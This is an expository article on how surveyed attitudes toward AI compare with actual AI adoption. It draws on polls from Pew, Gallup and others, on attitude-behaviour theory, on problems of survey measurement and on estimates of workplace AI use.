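# Stated attitudes and revealed adoption as guides to how society will accept AI

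## What stated attitudes and revealed adoption measure

Stated attitudes and revealed adoption are two kinds of evidence about how a society receives a new technology. A stated attitude is what a person tells a survey they think or feel about the technology, such as worry, trust or approval. Revealed adoption is what people do with it, as their use, purchases or usage records show. Attitudes to AI are currently less favourable than its adoption would suggest. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49% of them used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, while 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and only 16% expected a positive effect.

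The same person may draft emails with a chatbot every morning and still expect AI to do the country harm. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, an overview of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it, and warn that neither translates directly into how they act. Pollsters have mostly asked what people think. The overview draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, the vast majority of which concern knowledge and beliefs.

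Stated intentions, which are what people tell a survey they will do, are a third kind of evidence, between stated attitudes and revealed adoption. For example, Pew asked adults who did not use chatbots whether they would start within a year, and roughly seven in ten thought it unlikely. Intentions are still self-reported, but they concern the respondent's own behavior, so researchers can check later whether people did what they said.

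### Use, approval and permission

"Acceptance" can mean that people use a technology, that they approve of it, or that laws and institutions permit it. Often one of these happens without the others. A student may rely on a chatbot she thinks is bad for her, and a city council may bar driverless taxis that passengers like.

The council in that example is a gatekeeper, a body that decides whether people get to choose a technology at all. Retailers, employers, schools and regulators can also be gatekeepers, and their decisions make adoption figures harder to interpret. If supermarkets decline to stock a food, its sales are zero even though no shopper has refused it. If an employer requires staff to use an AI tool, usage is high even though few of them may have wanted it.

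Usage records are direct evidence of use. Approval is a state of mind, so surveys measure it more directly. Permission is harder to measure because it depends on votes, lawsuits, purchasing rules and officials' judgement, which neither surveys nor usage records capture. Public opinion can still influence all of these, and Dreksler and colleagues expect it to shape where AI policy will go as well as where it should go.

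### Preferences from choices, attitudes from answers

Economists have long preferred to watch what people choose. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938, when his colleagues doubted that anyone could measure the satisfaction a good brings. If a shopper buys basket *x* at prices *p* when basket *y* would have cost no more (*p·y* ≤ *p·x*), the shopper has revealed a preference for *x* over *y*. A consistent shopper will not later pick *y* when *x* is also affordable. An observer can infer these preferences from prices and purchases, without interviewing the shopper.

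By the same reasoning, a chatbot subscription, or an hour spent with a free chatbot, is evidence that the user preferred it to the alternatives, assuming there were any. Whether the choice also leaves the user better off is a separate and disputed question. Economists also estimate willingness to pay, which is the most a person would pay for a product. This method falls between asking people what they think and watching what they do, and good experiments use real money.

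Psychologists asked people questions and found that the answers did not match their behaviour. The classic case is a 1934 study by the sociologist Richard LaPiere. He travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple during a period of open prejudice against Asians, and expected frequent refusals. Of the 251 hotels, restaurants and similar establishments they visited, one turned them away. Six months later he wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said they would not.

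The study has obvious weaknesses. The person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk or waiter who served the couple, and the letter was about an unnamed member of a group, while the clerk had met two particular people. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, say that many later writers misread the study as proof that attitudes and behaviour diverge. LaPiere understood an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so on his view the discrepancy was between people's true attitudes and what the questionnaire measured. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes him describing what it measured as "a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

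LaPiere still thought questionnaires suitable for matters that stay symbolic, and gave the example of predicting votes from political opinions. This exception matters for AI because some of the decisions that will determine its future will be made by vote.

### The principle of compatibility

By the 1960s social psychologists had accumulated many studies in which attitudes barely predicted behaviour. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein attributed this to how researchers had paired measures of attitude with measures of behaviour. Any act has a target (what it is directed at), an action, a context and a time, and an attitude can be more or less specific about each. In their review of the evidence, *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), they found strong relations only where the attitude and the act corresponded closely on at least the target and the action. The principle of compatibility is that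 an attitude predicts an act best when both concern the same thing at the same level of detail.

Ajzen used religion to illustrate what general attitudes predict in an interview with Tornikoski and Maalaoui (2019), *Exploring the Theory of Planned Behavior*. A person's attitude to the church is a poor guide to whether they attend services, so a researcher who wants to predict attendance should ask about attending. The general attitude does predict the whole pattern of church-related behaviour, added up over donations, attendance, religious reading and so on.

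For *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, Davidson and Jaccard (1979) surveyed the same respondents over time. A textbook chart of their data, *Predicting Behavior*, shows that women's use of the contraceptive pill was unrelated to their general attitude to birth control but correlated with their attitude to taking the pill. Widhiarso, Steyer and Perossa (2025) give a similar example in *Construct-irrelevant item attributes*, writing that the questionnaire item "I intend to register as an organ donor this year" predicts registration much more accurately than "I support organ donation".

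*Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, a 2025 review, notes that individual studies find larger effects with well-matched measures, but that nobody has yet tested this across the literature by coding studies for how well their measures match. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its typical size is less certain.

Pew's question about society and the act of using a chatbot tomorrow differ on all four elements. The question's target was AI in general, a term that brings very different things to mind. When Pew asked what people thought of first, 29% of respondents named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. The act's target is one product. The question mentioned no action by the respondent, and it covered a whole society over two decades, whereas the act takes place at one desk on one day. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect that worried respondents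 will avoid chatbots. Pew's question to non-users about the next 12 months is a much better match, since it specifies the product, the act and the period and leaves only the context open.

Ajzen's later work, the theory of planned behaviour, helps to explain why the mismatch matters. It treats a person's attitude to an act as a sum over the consequences that come readily to mind:

attitude = *b₁e₁* + *b₂e₂* + … + *bₙeₙ*

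Here *b* is how likely the person thinks a consequence is, and *e* is how good or bad they consider it. In this invented example, likelihood runs from 1 to 7 and value from −3 to +3. A woman with a report to finish thinks a chatbot will very probably save her time (6 × 2 = 12) and may make a small mistake (3 × −1 = −3). She is convinced that AI will harm society, and thinks this very bad, but she does not believe that her own session tomorrow will cause that harm (1 × −3 = −3). The total is +6, and she opens the chatbot. The total includes how likely she thinks her own session is to harm society, but not her conviction that AI in general will.

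The gap between what people say and what they do probably widens with distance in time. Ajzen pointed Tornikoski and Maalaoui to research showing that people think about distant acts in broad, abstract terms and about near ones in practical detail. Someone asked about the next 20 years is therefore likely to think in general terms, while someone with a deadline tomorrow is likely to think about practical details.

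In the theory, intention depends not only on attitude to the act but also on perceived social pressure and on whether people believe they can perform the act. They then carry out the intention only as far as they are actually able to. Someone may use a chatbot despite disliking chatbots because all her colleagues use one, or may like the idea but not know how to begin.

General worry about AI can still be a useful signal. If attitudes to the church predict a broad pattern of religious conduct, then attitudes to AI should predict a broad pattern of AI-related conduct, which could include votes, petitions and objections to a new data centre as well as product choices. This inference from the principle implies that worry may predict whether people will permit AI better than it predicts whether they will use it.

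### Instruments and their errors

Analysts can observe attitudes and adoption rates only through instruments, and each instrument tends to produce its own kind of error.

| Instrument | What it provides | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability poll (random recruitment) | Attitudes, intentions, self-reported use | Most people decline to take part, and those who agree may differ from the rest in ways that weighting misses. |
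| Opt-in poll (volunteers) | The same | Volunteers select themselves, and people who sign up for online surveys may be unusually at ease with technology. |
| Intention question | Expected future use | Respondents must imagine a situation they have not met, with prices and pressures they cannot foresee. |
| Self-reported use | Past or present use | People forget, misjudge how often they do things, or shade the answer. |
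| Company logs | Recorded use of one firm's product | Logs count accounts rather than people, and leave out rival products. |
| Device tracking | Recorded use across products | Tracking covers only people who agree to it, on the devices they enrol. |
| Sales figures | Purchases | A buyer may never use the product, and free use leaves no sale. |

Pew recruits its survey panel by mailing invitations to addresses drawn at random from a postal file. About 12% of households responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those respondents agreed to join the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active by 2026, and 87% of the panellists in the February sample answered. The cumulative response rate was therefore 3%. Pew then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, party, frequency of internet use and other traits. The published margin of error, plus or minus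 1.6 percentage points, accounts for chance variation in who was sampled, but not for any differences between the 3% and everyone else that those traits fail to capture.

Opt-in samples are not even drawn at random, and readers cannot always tell whether a poll used one. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI, with a median sample of 607 people. Fourteen papers claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently. The label does not guarantee accuracy either. The review cites British surveys described as nationally representative, one of which put the smoking rate of Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%. Question wording and order can also change the results of both random-sample and opt-in polls.

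Widhiarso and colleagues note that some methodologists advise against all hypothetical questions, including questions about intentions, and would ask only about actual behaviour. But reports of behaviour depend on memory and are open to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. People may also use AI without knowing it. One in ten of Pew's respondents could not say whether they ever read the AI summaries above their search results.

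Even tests of whether people act on their intentions can rely on self-report. In *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, Ajzen works through a study of patients recovering from surgery. The questions about attitude and intention all use the same phrase to describe exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months. Three months later, the researchers ask the patients whether they did it. Patients who remember saying they would exercise have a motive to answer yes, which could make intentions look more reliable than they are. Usage records avoid both this problem and lapses of memory. But they don't show why people used a product or whether they were glad to, and when the records belong to a company, the company usually decides what counts as an active user.

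### Ever, weekly and daily

Even with perfect measurement, a technology's adoption rate depends on how often someone must use it to count as a user. In Pew's survey, 49% of adults ever used a chatbot, 34% used one at least several times a week, and 24% used one daily.

How much an adoption rate shrinks when it is measured over a shorter period depends on whether the same people keep coming back. Suppose ten out of 100 people use a chatbot in any given week. If it is a different ten each week, and each person uses it once, the weekly rate is 10%, the four-week rate is 40%, and after ten weeks everyone has used one, though only one or two people do on an average day. If the same ten people use it every day, the daily, weekly and "ever" rates are all 10%. A high "ever" rate can therefore mean that many people have tried a chatbot but few use it regularly. The "ever" rate also cannot fall within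 a fixed group of people, because anyone who has tried the technology still counts after giving it up. When users abandon it, only the weekly and daily rates drop.

Small changes of wording matter for the same reason. In 2024 Pew asked, "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and 33% of adults said they had. In 2026 it asked, "Do you ever use" one. A person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up would answer yes to the older question and no to the newer one, so by itself this change makes the growth between the two surveys look smaller than it was. Another change may make the growth look larger. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots and counted the remaining 28% as non-users, although a few of them may have used one without knowing what it was called.

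## Chatbots: rising use alongside rising worry

Americans' use of chatbots has grown quickly since 2023, and changes in Pew's wording cannot account for the growth. For those changes to explain the whole 16-point rise since 2024, more than half of the 28% who had not heard of chatbots that year would have had to be using them without knowing the name. Pew also asked about ChatGPT separately, with the same wording in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the share who had ever used it rose from 18% to 23% to 34%. In 2026 Pew switched to the narrower "ever use" wording for ChatGPT too, and Gottfried and colleagues still found a rise to 44%.

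Attitudes have moved less steadily. The polling company Gallup and Bentley University regularly ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that opinion worsened this year after improving for two years.

| Share of US adults who… | Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
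| have used ChatGPT (2026: ever use it) | Gottfried and colleagues | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| have used any chatbot (2026: ever use one) | Gottfried and colleagues | – | 33% | – | 49% |
| think they interact with AI several times a day or more | Gottfried and colleagues | – | 27% | 31% | 36% |
| think AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| think AI does more harm than good (ages 18–29 only) | Gallup | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

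Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good ended almost where it began. That second share rose well above its 2023 level only among young adults.

### Who counts as a user

Estimates of how many Americans use AI depend partly on whether the survey question is about chatbots or AI in general. In February 2026, 24% of adults told Pew that they used a chatbot daily, but 51% thought they interacted with any kind of AI at least once a day. In an October poll, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 56% reported using AI every week, whereas 34% of Pew's respondents had used a chatbot at least several times a week. Navigator's broader term, its lower threshold and eight months of growth could all contribute to that difference.

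When Gallup developed questions for its global research on AI, it found strong differences even among daily users. People who used AI once a day differed from those who used it several times a day in both what they did with it and how they felt about it, so Gallup split the category. Two thirds of Pew's daily chatbot users are in the heavier group.

Company user counts and device tracking measure something different from surveys. Pew's 44% for ChatGPT corresponds to about 120 million of roughly 270 million US adults, with a sampling error of about four million either way. A company's count of active accounts usually includes teenagers and people outside the US, so it can keep growing after most American adults have signed up. The company also counts use within a set period, such as a week or a month, while Pew let respondents decide what "ever use" meant.

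Researchers who track devices can restrict their panel to American adults, so their results should come closer to Pew's. They would find more use than Pew when people forget or hide their chatbot use, and less when people use chatbots on office computers outside the panel. A forecaster needs a survey or a tracked panel to estimate the share of a population that uses chatbots, but company logs are better evidence of how much people use them.

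### What Americans say about AI

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026, all with probability samples of US adults. In every one, more people were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. The ratio of concerned to excited was more than five to one, up from about two to one when Pew first asked in November 2021.

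Some of that shift may come from the wording. In 2021 Pew referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn to do things like recognising speech or pictures, a fairly unthreatening description. In 2026 it said only "artificial intelligence (AI)". The technology called AI had also changed. ChatGPT did not exist in November 2021, so respondents to the two surveys were judging different things.

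Opinion leans negative in all five surveys, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the answer options. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, which let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% of Americans chose that answer, 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. In Quinnipiac University's telephone poll in March, 55% expected more harm and 34% expected more good.

A middle answer can also hide strong feelings. Someone who is "equally concerned and excited" may feel both strongly or hardly feel either. Ipsos' survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both. Americans' extreme views of AI are mostly negative. Roser cites an Ipsos poll from October in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

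The recent negative turn in the Bentley-Gallup series is sharpest among adults under 30. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% to 75% in one year, and Gallup reports that the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. Between 2023 and 2026, Americans as a whole became less likely to think that AI is worse than people at driving and at giving financial or medical advice, so a lower opinion of AI's abilities is unlikely to explain the turn.

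Navigator's October poll is evidence to the contrary. It found 46% of Americans favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable, compared with 42% and 51% in September. This may be a recovery from an unusually negative month. Net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) among Republicans was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. Among men aged 55 and over, it went from +10 to −10 to +12. Navigator Research notes that AI leaders called for slower development in September, amid warnings about the technology's dangers, and that President Trump held a summit with AI companies shortly before the October poll. The Ipsos poll in Roser's comparison took place a few days after Navigator's, and its respondents were still more negative than positive. However, they were judging AI's effect on society rather than saying whether they viewed it favourably.

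Weekly use in Navigator's polls rose by seven points between December and October, while favourability in both of those groups fell steeply and then roughly recovered. Favourability can move ten points in a month, so it is a poor guide to adoption, which changes more gradually.

### Whether attitudes track use

A country can have many chatbot users and many pessimists without anyone being both. Pew found that 49% of people overall use chatbots and 40% expect AI to harm society, which add up to less than 100%, so the two groups might not overlap. Among adults under 30, however, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, so at least 14% must do both. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports a more direct figure from a Gallup study of 37 countries, in which 68% of daily AI users in the United States said they were worried.

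However, worried people use AI less. In Navigator's October poll, 35% of respondents with an unfavourable view of AI used it, compared with 56% of all respondents. If both figures refer to weekly use, about 73% of the other respondents used it weekly.

The 37-country study found the same pattern among individuals on a larger scale. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026 for Microsoft, which sells AI products. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) summarises the overall result as more optimism than concern, with high levels of worry in Western countries. Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse,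 Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people who used AI more often generally trusted it more and worried less. Gallup asked only whether people trusted AI to provide accurate information, not whether they trusted it on safety, fairness or privacy.

The pattern is less consistent between countries. Countries with higher adoption tended to report more positive feelings, but the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", although its results do not yet include Germany or France. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the study, suggested to Gault that people who are generally worried or stressed may carry those feelings into their answers about AI. He added that the data cannot separate general feelings from feelings about AI.

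Demographic groups within the United States follow no single rule at all, as these figures from Gottfried and colleagues illustrate.

| US adults, February 2026 | Ever use a chatbot | Expect AI to harm society | Expect AI to benefit society | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 21% |
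| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% | 19% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% | 8% |
| Women | 47% | 43% | 11% | 15% |
| Men | 50% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 24% | 30% | 8% |

Adults under 30 and upper-income adults use chatbots at the same rate, but 48% of the younger group expect AI to harm society, compared with 33% of the upper-income group. Asian Americans use chatbots the most and are the least pessimistic, a pattern that persists after Pew adjusts for gender, age, income and education. The gap between young and old exists partly because older people answer "not sure" more often. Excluding those answers, 52% of under-30s and 44% of over-65s expect harm, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8.

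*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) examined whether worry about AI's effect on society holds back women's use in particular in Britain. It used a government survey of about 9,200 adults from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap between men and women was 16.8 percentage points among people who saw AI as a risk to mental health, and 4.7 points among people optimistic about AI's effect on society.

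They then built separate statistical models for men and women in three age bands to predict who was a weekly user. An index of four worries (mental health, the environment, data privacy and jobs) contributed more to the predictions for women than for men in every band. Among adults aged 18 to 35, it was the second most important predictor for women and the fifth for men. But the models were weak, scoring between 0.61 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

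Stephany and Duszynski matched respondents from 2023 with similar people from 2024. Among young women, 14% used AI in 2023, compared with 34% of their more optimistic counterparts a year later. The corresponding figures for young men were 22% and 38%. The researchers treat only the women's increase as statistically significant, but increases of 20 and 16 points are so close that this is weak evidence of a difference between the sexes. They also say none of their results is causal.

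Later American figures complicate the British result. In 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot, but by 2026 the gap was 3 points. Women were still more pessimistic than men about AI's effects on society and on themselves, so their greater worry evidently did not stop them from trying chatbots. It may affect how often they use them, since 27% of men and 20% of women do so daily. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that professional use of AI rose between April and November 2025 from 48% to 61% among men and from 34% to 49% among women.

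These findings are compatible because a relationship that holds among individuals can disappear or reverse when groups are compared. The example below uses 100 Americans under 30 and 100 over 65, with the rates of use and pessimism that Pew found. Pew did not publish separate pessimism rates for users and non-users in each age group, so that split is invented.

| | Users | Pessimists among users | Non-users | Pessimists among non-users |
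|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 66 | 30 (45%) | 34 | 18 (53%) |
| Over 65 | 23 | 6 (26%) | 77 | 29 (38%) |
| Both groups | 89 | 36 (40%) | 111 | 47 (42%) |

In each age group, users are less pessimistic than non-users, as in Gallup's study. But young people use AI more and are also more pessimistic, because something else about being young, perhaps expected job losses, makes both users and non-users more pessimistic. An analyst who ignored age would therefore find almost no difference between users and non-users. Similarly, worry could deter British women more than British men even if young women used AI more than old men.

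The example doesn't show whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or comfortable people choose to use it. Diego-Rosell told Gault that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs". A third factor could also produce both use and comfort, such as a secure, well-paid job in which a chatbot is useful and unthreatening. The British matching has the same weakness, since a woman may have become optimistic because she started using AI.

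Millions of Americans took up chatbots between 2025 and 2026, and opinion got worse. This counts against the theory that familiarity alone will reduce worry. Chatbot use could still reassure each individual, with alarming news outweighing that effect. The average user could also become more worried without anyone changing their mind, because people who adopt a technology after its early enthusiasts are more doubtful.

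### Tests of what people say about their own use

All these comparisons rely on self-reported use. Two studies suggest that people underreport it, although each has a gap in its reasoning.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) compared what people said they would do with what others did. Its 24 small tasks each take less than five minutes, such as naming an Olympic medalist, finding a spelling error or adding 27 and 56. One sample read the tasks and said whether they would rather do them alone or with an AI model. A separate sample of 498 people did four tasks each, with a chatbot available under the answer box. The first sample chose AI for 33% of tasks, and the second used it for 47%. On the easier version of each task, the figures were 20% and 38%. For five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% of the first sample said they would want AI, but between 21% and 54%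 of the people who did those tasks used it.

Yu and colleagues kept the samples separate so that nobody would feel bound by an earlier answer, so they cannot say whether any individual misjudged their own behaviour. Some people took part in both samples, and all participants were paid volunteers from an online platform who had little at stake and may have wanted to finish quickly. The researchers also counted a single prompt as use, even if the participant was only curious or was checking an answer.

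Another problem is that the question asked "how would you prefer to complete it?", and a preference is not quite a forecast. The people who answered also had no chatbot on the page. By Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility, their answers matched the behaviour on the task but not fully on the action or the context. The 14-point gap is therefore good evidence that stated preferences understate use when a chatbot is within reach, but weaker evidence that people are unaware of their own habits.

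The other study looked at shame. In the winter of 2024–25, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas anonymously surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use of AI and their peers' use. About 60% said they used it, and about 90% said their peers did. According to the University of Chicago, the two figures should roughly agree because the students were describing the same population. The researchers then asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, and most pointed to shame. They said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do the work alone, The Hechinger Report recounts.

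Imas concluded that the true figure was close to 90%, partly because he saw ChatGPT open on laptops throughout his own classes. He conceded in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that nobody could be sure without a record of what students do on their computers, which device tracking would supply.

Students may well be overestimating how much their peers use AI. They see and hear about AI use but don't notice when someone isn't using it. One of the 98 students suggested that a small group of heavy users had given everyone else the wrong impression. The Hechinger Report points to research showing that students often overestimate their peers' drinking, drug use and sexual activity.

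The way the researchers asked about peers may also have inflated the figure. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share who believed the average student used AI. If exactly 60% of students use it, the typical student is a user, so perfectly informed respondents would all answer yes and the survey would record 100%. On that reading, the 90% result is not evidence that anyone concealed anything.

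This objection applies less to the questions about frequency. Students' median estimate for their peers was four to five days a week, while their most common answer about themselves was zero to one. But Imas was comparing two different statistics, and visibility could also lead students to overestimate how often their peers use chatbots.

Other methods don't rely on guesses about peers. In a list experiment, researchers give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, so no one has to admit to the sensitive behaviour, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates how common it is. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that they concealed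 AI cheating when asked directly. Another researcher, interviewed by Kapoor for the University of California, also used an indirect method and found AI cheating to be less widespread than earlier reports had claimed. But the data were two years old, and students could report cheating only if they recognised that their use broke the rules.

Students conceal cheating more than AI use in general, and they have more to hide than most adults. In a Pew survey, 3% of non-users gave fear of being judged as a major reason for avoiding chatbots. Students may also be growing more open. *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026) reports that 84% of students surveyed at another American university in spring 2026 said they used generative AI at least weekly. The surveys covered different universities, so they don't show a trend. But if AI use is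 becoming less embarrassing, some of the growth in reported use reflects greater candour, and actual use has risen more slowly than the surveys imply.

### Why people use what worries them

Pew's respondents are less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society, but pessimists outnumber optimists on both questions. On society over the next 20 years, 40% expect a bad effect and 16% a good one. On themselves, the figures are 31% and 23%. This partly supports the most obvious explanation for use rising alongside worry, which is that people expect AI to be good for them and bad for everyone else. But among adults under 30, the heaviest users, 37% expect AI to affect them badly and 20% expect it to affect them well, so the explanation cannot apply to many young users.

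The contrast between the present and the future is stronger. Of the chatbot users Gottfried and colleagues surveyed, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said chatbots hurt it. When asked about how informed they were, 58% said chatbots helped and 10% said they hurt. Few saw any effect on their happiness or relationships, and a quarter said they enjoyed using chatbots "not too much" or "not at all". People might describe a useful tool this way. Its benefit comes today, while the harm comes over two decades and would not be prevented by giving up the tool.

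People may also use chatbots for a benefit they don't actually get. Yu and colleagues asked people to estimate how long small tasks would take with and without AI, and compared the estimates with other people's actual times. People expected AI to save 56 seconds per task. It saved about 7, which was not distinguishable from chance, and it made the easier tasks 10 seconds slower, mostly because writing or pasting prompts took time. The tasks were trivial and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older model, so the result does not extend to a day's programming. But it does mean that heavy use of a chatbot is not enough to prove that the user benefits from it.

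It is harder to tell from the American data whether worry about society keeps people from using chatbots. Among people who did not use them, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave concern about their personal information and 45% gave distrust of the answers. These reasons concern the product and its effect on the user. Pew did not include harm to society among the reasons respondents could choose.

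Another explanation is that people increasingly use AI without choosing to. Search engines now place AI summaries above their results, and 60% of US adults say they read them. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries but use no chatbot. Their AI use shows little more than a preference for a familiar search engine. It probably inflates the level of use measured by broad questions, such as Navigator's about weekly use of AI.

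Defaults explain much less of the growth in chatbots. Google, Microsoft and Meta build chatbots into products people already have, and 24% of adults use Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI. But 44% use ChatGPT, which most people have to seek out. They are about nine tenths of all chatbot users, so not many people can have become users only because a chatbot came with a product they had.

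Habit is the only explanation that researchers have tested in a randomised experiment. Yu and colleagues assigned 592 people to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Working alone made no difference compared with filling in the questionnaire, so the effect came from using AI. The tasks were faster to do alone on average, but people who had started with AI were less likely to agree that this was so.

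The researchers chose at random who started with AI, so the experiment, unlike the surveys, establishes the direction of cause. Starting with AI made people use it more afterwards and judge its speed more favourably. But the researchers measured the effect within minutes, so people may simply have carried on with the method they had just used. The researchers also did not ask whether participants had become less worried about AI's effect on society.

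If the effect lasts, it would help explain why people who worry about AI keep using it, since they can act out of habit without reconsidering each time. It cannot explain why people try a chatbot for the first time, as millions must have done for use to rise from 33% to 49%. Most of them presumably expected some benefit or felt pressure from people around them who already used one.

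## AI tools at work: chosen use and required use

People who use a chatbot at home usually do so by choice. An employee may use one because the company has paid for it, a manager recommends it, or the job now requires it. Workplace adoption figures therefore reflect employers' preferences as well as workers'.

In a random sample of US employees in August, 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) puts overall use at 21% in mid-2023.

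### Why the estimates disagree

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses at a time, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026).

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compared the Census survey with two others from late 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, individuals answer questions about generative AI. For its Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Atlanta Fed asks senior executives about their firms, then weights each firm by its number of employees.

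| Survey | Who answers | What the figure describes | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Employees | Employees using AI at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers using generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Census | Businesses | Firms using AI in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% |
| Business Uncertainty | Executives | Share of the workforce at firms using AI | November 2025 | 78% |

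Allen attributes most of the variation to whom each survey samples and what it counts. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they use AI the most. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six Census surveys up to early October. The rate was 40.7% for these large firms, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and about 23% for smaller ones. Counting every firm once gives:

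0.950 × 23 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23%

Weighting the same answers by employment gives:

0.266 × 23 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34%

Weighting matters, but it cannot fully explain the executives' 78%. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer version of the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26. They found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore closes 14 of the 60 points between the Census and executive figures. No weighting by firm size could close the rest, because the rate was far below 78% even among the largest firms.

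Differences in the questions and in who answers them probably explain much of the remaining gap. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to cover any business function. The rate among the largest firms went from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February, a jump that could be mistaken for rapid growth in use. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still report only substantial uses of AI. About one in ten said they did not know whether their firm used it. Executives may know more, but they may also feel pressure to present their firms as efficient and up to date.

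Renaming the technology had much less effect. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and gave the old term in brackets. Kent Applied's table shows a rate of 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the two surveys after it.

The Census figures also seem too low given what workers report. In November 2025, 35% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they had used generative AI at work in the previous week. Their employers must account for at least 35% of all workers, and probably far more, since few firms have a workforce in which everyone uses AI. Yet the Census rate weighted by employment was 32%. The Census survey covers a somewhat different population (it leaves out government, for example), and only about 10% of businesses responded to it. Even so, the people who filled in the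 form for their firms probably missed some of their colleagues' AI use or decided that it did not count.

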